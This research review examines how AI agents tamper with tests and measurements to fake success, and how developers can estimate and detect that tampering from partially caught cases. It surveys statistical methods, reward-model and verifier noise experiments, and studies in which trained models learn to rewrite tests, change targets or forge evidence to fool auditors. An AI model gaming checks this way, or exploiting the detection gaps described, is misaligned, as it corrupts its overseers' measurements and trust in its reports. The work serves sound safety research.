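Their method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all positives. In the running example, this means reviewers catch every type of tampering at one constant rate *c*. The chance of a note is then *c* times the chance of tampering, so one can train an ordinary model to predict the notes and divide its output by *c*. To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto average the model's output over labelled cases left out of its training. If those cases are certain to be positive, the model should score each of them exactly *c*.

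This can work very well when the assumption holds. Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled 20% of the positives at random. They estimated *c* at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2, from only 20 labelled validation points.

On the company's records, an ideal model of the notes gives crude tampering a score of 0.8, subtle tampering 0.014 and honest work 0. Of the 100 caught cases, 96 are crude and four are subtle, so the average is

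(96 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.014)/100 ≈ 0.77

The company would conclude that its reviewers catch 77% of tampering and that the agent tampered on about 130 tasks (100/0.77). The true figures are 25% and 400. The average is too high because it includes only caught cases, most of which are of the type that reviewers are good at catching.

The method also divides the 30 extra cases wrongly between crude and subtle tampering. It attributes about 29 to crude tampering, although reviewers missed only 24 crude cases, and about one to subtle tampering, where they missed 276. Someone who didn't know which records had been tampered with could still detect a problem, because dividing 0.8 by 0.77 gives crude tampering a probability of 1.04, and a probability cannot exceed 1. But real models are noisy, and a company could easily dismiss an excess of 4% as estimation error.

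A constant detection rate also isn't enough. Suppose reviewers did catch a random 25% of 400 cases of tampering, but the agent had also made 400 legitimate changes to outdated tests that look the same in the records. The model would give all 800 tasks a score of 100/800, or 0.125, and the company would estimate that the agent had tampered 800 times. Elkan and Noto's estimate of *c* works only if positives look clearly different from everything else in the records.

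*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether the labelled cases, here the caught tampering, are a random sample of all positives. The test adds the most suspicious unlabelled records to the labelled ones until the group is as large as the whole positive class should be, then checks whether the labelled cases look like a random draw from that group. It therefore needs the true number of positives. With the correct figure of 400, the company would find that crude tampering makes up 96% of the caught cases and 30% of the group. If it entered 100, the number it had caught, the group would contain only the caught cases and the test could never reject the assumption that they are a random sample.

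### When detection depends on the record

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) allows the detection rate, *e*(*x*), to vary with the record's features. If the company knew *e*(*x*), it could correct the bias by weighting each caught case by 1/*e*(*x*), the number of tampered tasks it stands for. Each caught crude case would count as 1.25 tasks and each caught subtle case as 70, which gives 96 × 1.25 + 4 × 70 = 400, the right total.

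To train a model on these weights, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis enter each caught case twice, once labeled as tampering, with weight 1/*e*, and once labeled as honest work, with the negative weight 1 − 1/*e*. The negative weights cancel the missed cases, which would otherwise count as honest. The four caught cases of subtle tampering, at −69 each, exactly offset the 276 that were missed, and the 96 caught cases of crude tampering, at −0.25 each, offset the 24 that were missed.

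The correction is right on average, but it rests on very few cases when detection is rare. If each subtle case has an independent 1.4% chance of detection, the number caught varies by about two from one data set to the next. Each caught case stands for 70 tasks, so the estimate of 280 has a standard error of about 140. An error in *e* can distort the estimate as much. The company would infer 800 cases if it put the detection rate for subtle tampering at 0.5%, but only 80 if it put the rate at 5%. *PUe* (2026), which combines this kind of weighting with neural networks, warns that a wrong estimate of the detection rate can cause a large bias when the estimate is close to zero.

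If reviewers never catch a type of tampering, weighting cannot restore it, because there are no labeled examples to weight. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in assuming that every kind of positive has some chance of being labeled. Its example of biased labeling is public blocklists in computer security, which tend to contain the widely known kinds of malicious data.

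### When the records determine the detection rate

The company doesn't know *e*(*x*) and can learn only the product *z*(*x*)*e*(*x*) from its notes. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, observe that nobody can recover the two factors from this product without further assumptions. Bekker and Davis mention an especially awkward solution that fits the data perfectly, in which reviewers catch all the tampering and the model of tampering just predicts the notes. For the company's records, this solution is the earlier explanation in which 300 of the 400 changes to the tests were legitimate.

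One solution is available if the company knows that detection depends on only some of the information the judge has. Suppose reviewers saw only a list of file changes, while the judge also receives a log of every command the agent ran. The company can then group together records that looked the same to reviewers. The detection rate is constant within each group, so Elkan and Noto's assumption holds there even though it fails overall.

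The company still has to distinguish a low detection rate from a low tampering rate within each group. Bekker and Davis show that it can do this if every group contains some records that are certain to be positive. Their example is finding commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial whatever tags the labeller saw. For the company, the equivalent might be a logged command that copies the program's wrong output into the test. If 70 of the 280 subtle cases contain that command and reviewers caught one of the 70, the group's detection rate is 1/70, or 1.4%. Dividing the group's four caught cases by this rate gives 280, which includes the 210 cases without the command.

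With one caught case the estimate would be extremely rough. The method also requires somebody to know a sure sign of subtle tampering that reviewers had not been using. Bekker and Davis relax this requirement by fitting a model of the class and a model of detection together, expecting both to change smoothly from one group to the next. They also push the estimated detection rates down during training, to keep the procedure away from the solution in which reviewers catch everything. In their tests on data whose labelled cases really were a random sample, their method's estimate of the share of positives was off by 8 percentage points on average, while Elkan and Noto's was off by 27.

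Researchers have tried several other assumptions:

- Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the chance of being positive and the chance of detection both follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped. The product then determines both curves, but not which is which. A further assumption about which curve responds more strongly to the features has to settle that.
- Positives that look more like negatives may be less likely to get a label, as when a disease has few symptoms. The survey by Bekker and Davis shows that the model of the labels then keeps the true ranking. But two records that are equally certain to be positive must have the same detection rate. Crude and subtle tampering break this rule if the full log gives both away and reviewers look only at the files.
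- Kumagai and colleagues use a confidence score for each labelled case, meaning the probability that a record with those features is positive. Dividing the chance of a note by this probability gives *e*(*x*). Their method can still learn the best ranking if the scores are too high or too low, provided that they put the records in the right order. A reviewer would have to rate the appearance of the record and ignore the fact that this particular case turned out to be tampering.
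- Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the labelled positives to differ arbitrarily from those the model will face later. They need unlabelled data from both populations, and the negatives must have the same distribution in each. A company could compare records from an old agent and a new one this way, but only if the new agent's honest work looked like the old one's.

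The last condition seems unlikely to hold for long, since developers replace agents in order to change how they work.

### Modelling misconduct and detection with two equations

Economists met the same problem in records of misconduct. In *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*, Poirier (2014) recalls a model he studied in 1980, in which an observer sees only the product of two yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcomes are "the agent tampered" and "a reviewer would notice", the product is 1 only for caught tampering. It is 0 whether the agent was honest or tampered unnoticed.

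Feinstein built a family of methods on this idea. The family takes its name from *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990). One equation gives the chance of misconduct from the characteristics of the person or firm, and another gives the chance of detection from the characteristics of the inspection. If the two are independent, the probability of a caught case is the product of these chances, *ze*, and the probability of any other case is 1 − *ze*. A computer then looks for the coefficients that make the whole set of records most likely. The model also assumes that inspectors never find misconduct where there was none.

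Suppose the company records tampering more often on long tasks. The agent may cheat more on long tasks, or reviewers may check them more closely. If length can appear in both equations, the data may fit either explanation. Stata's *bivariate probit with partial observability*, a guide to fitting Poirier's model in a statistics program, cautions that the model is particularly difficult to estimate when both equations use the same variables, and that the data may not determine the coefficients at all.

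A variable that affects only detection makes it possible to distinguish differences in detection from differences in tampering, because any change in the notes that goes with it must come from detection. The reviewer's identity is a natural choice. Suppose the company had randomly assigned 5,000 tasks to a quick team and 5,000 to a thorough team, and the quick team caught 20 cases of tampering while the thorough team caught 80. Random assignment gives both teams about the same amount of tampering, so the thorough team's detection rate must be about four times as high.

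This comparison gives the ratio of the two teams' catch rates, but not the rates themselves. They could be 10% and 40%, which implies 400 tampered tasks, or 5% and 20%, which implies 800. The thorough team cannot catch more than 100%, so there must be at least about 160. That is a higher minimum than the 100 the company could be sure of before, but the total is still unknown. A trick that both teams always miss would not affect the comparison.

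Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used the identity of tax examiners in this way, extending the model to allow for examiners who find only part of the evaded income. He estimated that the average examiner detected about half of it, but cautioned that the absolute level of detection is harder to establish than the differences between examiners. His model in effect compares examiners with the best ones in the data, and its estimate of the best examiners' detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the version. He suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners to establish the absolute level. The company could do the same with a trusted subset.

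The assignment has to be close to random. Feinstein notes that assigning systematically better auditors to some kinds of taxpayer can bias estimates of which groups evade more. The variable must also not affect the misconduct. An agent that could tell which team would review its work might tamper only when the quick team was reviewing, and reviewer identity would then affect both equations.

Without reference cases, the absolute level comes from the assumed shape of the curves. Hahn and colleagues tested how much that assumption matters with 2,000 simulated observations. A two-equation model of this type was much more accurate than their own method when its assumed form was correct, and badly wrong when it was not. In their method, the data determine only the chance of getting caught, and the analyst supplies a range of beliefs about detection, which produces a range of answers. A company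 that believed its reviewers caught between 1% and 5% of subtle tampering would estimate from its four caught cases that there were between 80 and 400 in total. I think reporting such a wide range is more honest when nobody has independently checked the detection rate.

### Deleting, relabelling or training a detector

The company can delete its 100 caught cases, label them as failures (as in the running example), or use them to train a separate model that detects tampering. The table gives the ideal scores for a judge that can distinguish crude tampering, subtle tampering and honest work, but can't tell whether honest work succeeded.

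| Use of the caught cases | Crude tampering | Subtle tampering | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Label them as failures | 0.20 | 0.986 | 0.625 |
| Label them as failures and correct other records that a detector flags as crude tampering | 0 | 0.986 | 0.625 |

Deletion is the worst choice for the judge. It removes only correct labels, so the 300 tampered tasks left in the data are all falsely labeled as successes. The contamination rate stays at 4.8%. Deletion does avoid rewarding subtle tampering more than crude tampering, which might keep an agent's tricks easier to spot, but it does so by giving both the highest possible score.

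Labelling the caught cases as failures deters an agent that can tamper only crudely, because the agent would earn 0.20 instead of 0.625. An agent that can tamper subtly would still earn 0.986, down from 1. Training against this judge could therefore replace crude tampering with subtle tampering, and fewer cases would be caught even if the agent cheated as often as before.

Unlike the judge, a separate detector estimates whether the agent tampered. An ideal detector trained to predict the notes scores crude tampering at 0.8, subtle tampering at 0.014 and honest work at 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags all 120 crude cases, including the 24 that reviewers missed. Correcting those 24 labels lowers the contamination rate only from 4.8% to 4.4%, because the 276 subtle fakes remain.

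A cut-off of 0.01 would also flag the subtle cases, but in practice a detector trained on four subtle examples could hardly distinguish a score of 0.014 from zero. If it also flagged 10% of honest work, the company would have 1,360 suspicious tasks, of which 400 involved tampering. Those tasks would be good candidates for a more thorough review, but the flag alone would not justify changing their labels. Roger and colleagues tested a related detector, a probe trained on failed attempts at tampering.

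The company could also stop treating recorded successes as known successes. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) describes how to train a classifier from known positives, unlabelled examples and a set of negatives that covers only a small part of the negative class. Here the known positives would be real successes from a trusted subset, the biased negatives would be the honest failures and caught tampering, and the 6,300 recorded successes would be unlabelled. The judge would then no longer learn from 276 subtle fakes marked as successes, although it would still have only four subtle cases marked as failures.

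## Experiments that vary the number and pattern of fake successes

In theory, random errors leave a judge's ranking intact if it has enough data, while errors tied to a recognisable feature can teach it to prefer bad work. Researchers can test this by corrupting a known share of labels they trust. Such experiments on judges mostly use pairs of chatbot responses, where a wrong label marks the worse response as better, rather than records of tasks. Other experiments introduce the errors while training an agent. They show how a flawed judge could affect the models trained against it, but not how a judge becomes flawed.

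### Random errors in a judge's training data

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small reward models to imitate an established one, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with labels that were either all correct or randomly wrong in 25% of cases, and trained four copies in each condition. They then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of *n* responses to the same prompt.

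In some runs, the true quality of the chosen response rose with *n* and then fell, even though the judge's score for it kept rising. When a judge compares more responses, the one it scores highest is more likely to be one it overrates. Random label errors worsened the decline, but it also occurred with correct labels.

The decline was easier to see in judges trained on less data, but larger datasets aren't necessarily safer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a judge trained on few examples can produce a misleading gain at small *n*, whereas the errors of a judge trained on more may lower true quality from the start. In a separate test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they reversed only the top 5% of a reward model's ranking. Even this small change meant that, once there were about 50 responses to choose from, a softer rule that sometimes took a lower-scoring response did about 10% better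 than always taking the highest-scoring one.

Random errors should also lower a judge's confidence. A reward model gives each response a score, and the chance it assigns to response A being better than response B is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the *margin*, *m*, is A's score minus B's. Suppose A is clearly better, but a random 10% of labels are wrong. The ideal chance is then 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. The ideal margin falls to 1.1 with 25% of labels wrong and reaches zero at 50%, so A still scores higher than B at any error rate below that.

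Wu (2026) observed this pattern in *Aligning to Illusions* after reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a reward model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved that of a model with 2 billion. Accuracy barely changed. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and it still agreed with the test labels more than 61% of the time with 30% reversed. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to half, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of all predictions to almost none, but confident mistakes did not become more common, which shows that the judge was losing its signal rather than learning the opposite one.

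Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage, however. The smaller model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs with 10% of labels reversed, and on 20% with 30% reversed. When half the labels were wrong, the judge's picks from as many as 64 responses were no better than random choices, yet the scores it gave those picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from. The dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed only 63% of the time, so even Wu's zero-error condition, which used the original labels, contained an unknown amount of noise.

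*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a reward model trained on ratings from a seven-point scale. Replacing 25% of the ratings with random ones left the model's benchmark score unchanged. In a test of what the paper calls "systematic" noise, moving ratings by one step had almost no effect, even when every rating was moved. But these shifts did not depend on the responses' content, so they were not the kind of systematic error that tampering produces.

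### Errors that follow a pattern

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest margins, where the two responses were hardest to tell apart, nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest margins changed its choice on 23%, not much more than random reversals did.

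This does not contradict the result from Menon and colleagues that errors on borderline cases are relatively harmless, because their result requires each label to be right more often than wrong, and Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. The experiment is good evidence that the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, but weaker evidence about which errors are worst, since reversing all the clearest labels might do serious harm too. One reason to worry about close calls is that simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggest a learner can detect reversals of clear-cut preferences, but no method can undo reversals of close ones.

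With tampering, the wrong labels accompany something visible in the record, and the closest equivalent in these experiments is a formatting habit. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs of responses and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always labelled as better. After training, they measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical response. An unbiased judge would prefer it 50% of the time.

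| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | Not reported | 79.5% |

About 500 pairs, whose labels made up less than 1% of the total, were enough to make the judge prefer bold text 88% of the time. According to the theory, so few were enough because these labels were the only ones from which the judge could learn about bold text, and all of them favoured it. Wu's judges, by contrast, tolerated a far higher rate of random errors because correct labels on similar pairs outnumbered the wrong ones.

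*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model and both kinds of formatting at once. The reward model trained with the added pairs preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, compared with 49% and 52.5% without those pairs.

These pairs are a milder fault than a fake success. The two responses had the same content, so a judge could favour bold text as a tie-breaker and still put a correct answer ahead of a wrong one. The 2025 paper includes a harder test, in which the judge had to choose between a better response and a worse one that began with "Yes, you are right." The researchers had added this flattering opening to 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs. They also varied how often it appeared on the preferred response rather than the rejected one. An ordinary reward model made the right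 choice this often:

| Flattery on the preferred response | In 20% of pairs | In 40% of pairs | In 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 91.0% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| 50% of the time | 84.9% | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| 70% of the time | 83.1% | 82.6% | 79.7% |

When flattery was equally common on preferred and rejected responses, making it four times as frequent had no real effect. When it was more common on preferred responses, the harm grew with the amount of flattery but stayed modest, presumably because 30% of the flattering openings were on rejected responses and the judge could also use the content of both responses to choose. For a judge of tampering, caught cases would serve as counterexamples, as the flattering openings on rejected responses did here.

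In the simulations from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversals concentrated on a feature unrelated to quality behaved like random ones when the features followed a normal distribution, but caused more trouble when the distribution was skewed. A consistent bias in one direction, however, does affect the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of raters choosing a response from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits those choices exactly would add about 0.12 to the response's margin.

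### Random errors in an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a later step, in which an agent trains on a faulty verifier's verdicts. In this work, only the agents are trained, and the verifiers are fixed rules.

Early results suggested that training can tolerate many random errors in its rewards. As Egashira and colleagues recount, Lv and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent could tolerate random reversals of up to 40% of its rewards with little loss of performance. Cai and colleagues found a larger loss that year but could recover it by correcting the training. In 2026, Rad and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that if the errors are random, learning can succeed as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With 40% of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so right answers still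 earn more on average.

Random reference answers are much worse than random reversals. According to Egashira and colleagues, Zhu and Kang found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that performance collapsed when random answers replaced the correct ones, while wrong answers taken from another model only reduced the gains. A verifier that checks against a random answer does not tend to favour right answers, so the model being trained has nothing to learn from.

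Egashira and colleagues compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which they consider more realistic. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task whose answers they could compute exactly, and built particular errors into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model answered correctly after training. Before training, the figures were about 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 16% for OLMo3-7B.

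| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

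Random errors and systematic false negatives did relatively little damage, although OLMo was 13.5 points behind after training with a verifier that rejected half of its correct answers. The models could avoid systematic false negatives by changing how they wrote. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

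Systematic false positives had a different effect because training did not steer the models away from them. In some runs accuracy stopped improving early, which the researchers call a *plateau*, and in others it fell almost to zero, a *collapse*. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

### Why one trigger word caused a plateau and another a collapse

Both word rules accepted any answer that contained the trigger word, right or wrong, and judged all other answers correctly. At the start, an ordinary answer had roughly a 20% chance of reward, and an answer with the trigger word had a 100% chance. The two words therefore offered the same advantage, but they had different effects because each led to a different way of answering.

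A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked through the problem much as before and usually got it right. But when a model learned to write "python", it produced something resembling a computer program, followed by an output that was nearly always wrong, because the model invented it without running any code. The reward strengthened this whole way of answering, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

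The training method explains why "Certainly" still held the models back. For each problem, the model writes four answers. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of the four earns a reward, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' is about −0.6. Training then makes the rewarded answer more likely and the others less likely. Once all four begin with "Certainly", they all earn a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model has nothing more to learn from, even if three of the four answers are wrong.

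To predict which phrases would do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a phrase. They computed advantages with a perfect verifier and averaged them over the answers containing the phrase. A positive value means that those answers tend to be better than the model's others. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

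| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as poorly associated with right answers, but it was rarer, and training on correct answers made it rarer still before the model could exploit it.

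The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict these results. In another test, the researchers narrowed a rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer to accept them on only one side. The narrower rule made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the models were now rewarded for consistently overestimating or underestimating. The result also depended on the agent: the rule that had ruined the other models did not harm an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, because it never wrote "python" during training.

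One variation resembles partly detected tampering. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, equivalent to a detection rate of 20%, the models learned much more slowly but no longer ended in a full collapse. At 50%, they did not exploit the word and learned almost normally, even though a 50% chance of reward was better than their initial accuracy of about 20%. Their honest success rate rose during training, and an agent that is right 90% of the time gains nothing from a 50% chance. Detection may therefore need to prevent tampering only until the agent becomes good at the task. On tasks that the agent never masters, detection would have to keep preventing it indefinitely.

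Using a perfect verifier occasionally also helped. Using it at one training step in ten mostly rescued the runs that would have plateaued, but runs that would have collapsed needed it at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

A learned judge that accepts tampering would play the same role in training as these faulty verifiers, so the warning about plateaus and collapse applies to it. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because they come from one arithmetic task and from errors that the researchers wrote by hand.

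### Tampered examples that an agent imitates

Fake successes can also reach an agent through the examples it imitates. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number puzzle. The agent has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57, using each number once. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything.

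The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produce about 16,000 worked attempts, or *traces*, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. About 1.2% of the kept traces, or roughly 187, were tampered with. They got in because the researchers kept every trace that passed, which is common practice. Audits of real records would have to show whether this contamination is typical.

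Eight smaller models first went through reinforcement learning without seeing the traces, with the test result as their main reward. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper anyway. The other six did not, so the researchers trained those on the traces and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The results varied widely:

- Qwen2.5-7B tampered on over 80% of problems at its peak during training. In the final evaluation it tampered on 96.3% when it always gave its most likely answer, and on 85% when it sampled more freely.
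- Qwen3-8B also peaked at between 80% and 90%, after a slower start.
- Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.
- Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, although it was about as large as the two worst affected.

Immediately after imitating the traces, all the models tampered on almost no problems, so a check at that point would have missed the tendency that reinforcement learning later amplified. The traces also taught a particular way of tampering. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered tampering without the traces, always changed the target. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share that cheated by writing in the expected answers rose from 3% to 38%.

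To check that the tampered traces were responsible, the researchers removed them and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition they tried. This worked because they could verify every trace exactly. They also left the traces in and reduced the reward for tampering during reinforcement learning. Even a penalty of 0.25, which reduced the reward for a tampered solution to 0.75, eventually brought the tampering rate below 20%. Tampered tasks in the running example also receive an average reward of 0.75, but here the program detected every case and the agent could become good at the honest task.

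Countdown-Code shows how contaminated records affect an agent that imitates them. A judge trained on the same records would learn to score tampering rather than perform it, so the 96% figure does not estimate how often such a judge would be fooled. But if developers used the same test to label the judge's records, every successful rewrite of the test would still count as a success, and an ideal judge that recognised the trick would give it the highest score.

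### Share or absolute number

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the contamination rate. They built datasets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% had been tampered with, and trained three small models on each.

| Model | Tampering rate after training with 5% | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |

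Tampering also began later when only 5% of the traces were tampered. The researchers conclude that the share of tampered traces is what matters. The experiment rules out dataset size as an explanation, but it cannot separate share from number, because every dataset had 2,000 traces and a higher share always meant more tampered traces (100, 200 or 400). The Qwen2.5-3B result is also hard to interpret, because the model had reached about 60% tampering without any traces. Training on a dataset that was 95% clean may have reduced its tampering.

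A comparison with the main experiment is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 187 tampered traces among 15,599, but reached about 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The model tampered far more after training on fewer tampered traces, which suggests that clean traces counteract tampered ones. This evidence is not decisive, because the two datasets also gave the model very different amounts of training. Research on data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples on purpose, has reported that a roughly constant number can be enough regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

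The experiments with formatting and flattery fit the theory that judges respond to how often similar-looking records carry a success label, so the overall share of fake successes is probably the wrong quantity to measure. The number of fake successes still matters, because judges need more examples to learn some patterns than others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 100 added pairs raised the preference for lists by about 20 points but the preference for bold by only 3.5, which is within the margin of error for the 200 test pairs.

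To settle the matter for judges, an experiment on outcome records would have to separately vary the number of fake successes, the number of honest records, and the proportion of similar tampering that reviewers caught. None of these studies did that. Roger and colleagues varied the share of fake successes, but for probes that detect tampering rather than judges.

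## Experiments on detecting tampering with several measurements and a trusted subset

Roger and colleagues came closest to testing the company's problem. They gave language models records with several measurements each, some falsified by tampering, and tried to identify the fake successes without any labeled examples of them. Their trusted subset contained only easy cases without tampering. As in the running example, one cannot tell from such a subset whether a judge has learned to predict the real outcome or only the measurements.

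Real developers might well end up in this position. They could get trusted records by first training an agent to imitate people, while its actions are still easy to follow. They could then switch to reinforcement learning, which would supply untrusted records because the agent's behaviour may become too hard to understand. Roger and colleagues kept tampering out of the trusted subset because labelling examples of tampering would take a further check, such as a careful human review, and they wanted methods that would still work if that check could miss tampering too.

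### The four datasets

The researchers built the tampering into fixed datasets instead of training an agent to tamper. A record counts as a success only if all its measurements are positive.

The first dataset turns the vault story into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" then makes one to four changes and a "robber" makes three to five. The program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the items in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. The researchers wrote 76 templates for trickier actions and 29 for actions that never produce a fake success, and trusted programs use only those 29.

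For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some, the AI plans to deceive the company's auditor, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 also predicted what the auditor would find by visiting the website, phoning the bank and checking the transactions, and whether the money would really be there. The "true" outcome is GPT-4's reading of the story. The trusted stories are in very simple English. To make the task harder, in some untrusted stories the AI really does earn the money, but by hacking or forgery, and in some, outsiders try to make a success look like a failure.

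The third dataset, text properties, is the most contrived. Each record contains a text and a list of conditions, such as "technical content", and every condition that the text meets triggers a change to the text. The judge has to say whether the text meets the last condition. Three measurements check the altered text for positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film, which are the changes that the last condition would trigger. Other conditions can trigger similar changes and so produce a fake success.

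In the fourth dataset, function correctness, the judge decides whether a short program does what its description requires, and the measurements are test results. One fake success is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes because the tests are only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is an accidental flaw in the tests, not tampering. The trusted subset consists of functions of four lines or fewer.

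| Dataset | Training records | Trusted share | Fakes among untrusted recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 20% | 20% |
| Stories | 3,825 | 11% | About 45% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | About 9% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | About 11% |

All four contamination rates are higher than the 4.8% in the running example. Three of the test sets contain an even larger share of fakes. This makes the results more precise without shifting AUROC, which does not depend on the mix of real and fake successes.

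### One vault program

In one of the fake successes, the protector replaces the function that measures shine with one that always returns 5, the diamond's value. It also puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list and replaces the vault's printed description with fixed text that mentions a diamond. The robber then removes the last item in the list, which is the diamond.

The shine measurement returns 5 because of the new function, the hardness measurement returns 5 because of the rock, and the description will always mention a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. The judge receives the program but not its output, so it has to infer what happened from the code.

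If the protector had not replaced the shine function and the rock was dull, the shine measurement would have failed while the other two passed. All three would have failed after an ordinary theft and passed with an undisturbed diamond, so the mixed result would have been a strong sign of measurement tampering.

### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other errors

The researchers hope, first, that failed tampering leaves evidence of this kind. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the two pictures contradict each other. Honest work done badly usually just fails, without producing such a contradiction. A model that has learned what failed tampering looks like might then recognise successful tampering too.

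The second hope is that the measurements agree for a different reason in real successes than in fake ones. When the diamond is in the vault, its presence explains all three measurements, in hard cases as well as easy ones. In a fake success, something else must make them agree. This idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at how a model arrives at its prediction, and accepting that the diamond is safe only if it appears safe for the normal reason.

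Roger and colleagues explain this with an imaginary robot that understands only how a model predicts measurements on trusted records. The robot inspects the model's prediction of the first measurement and has to guess the others. When the success is real, the robot recognises the step that computes that the diamond is present, so it expects the other measurements to agree. When the success is fake, it finds an unfamiliar calculation and has no basis for a guess. The argument holds only if the model computes once whether the diamond is present and uses the result for all its predictions, which a real model may not do.

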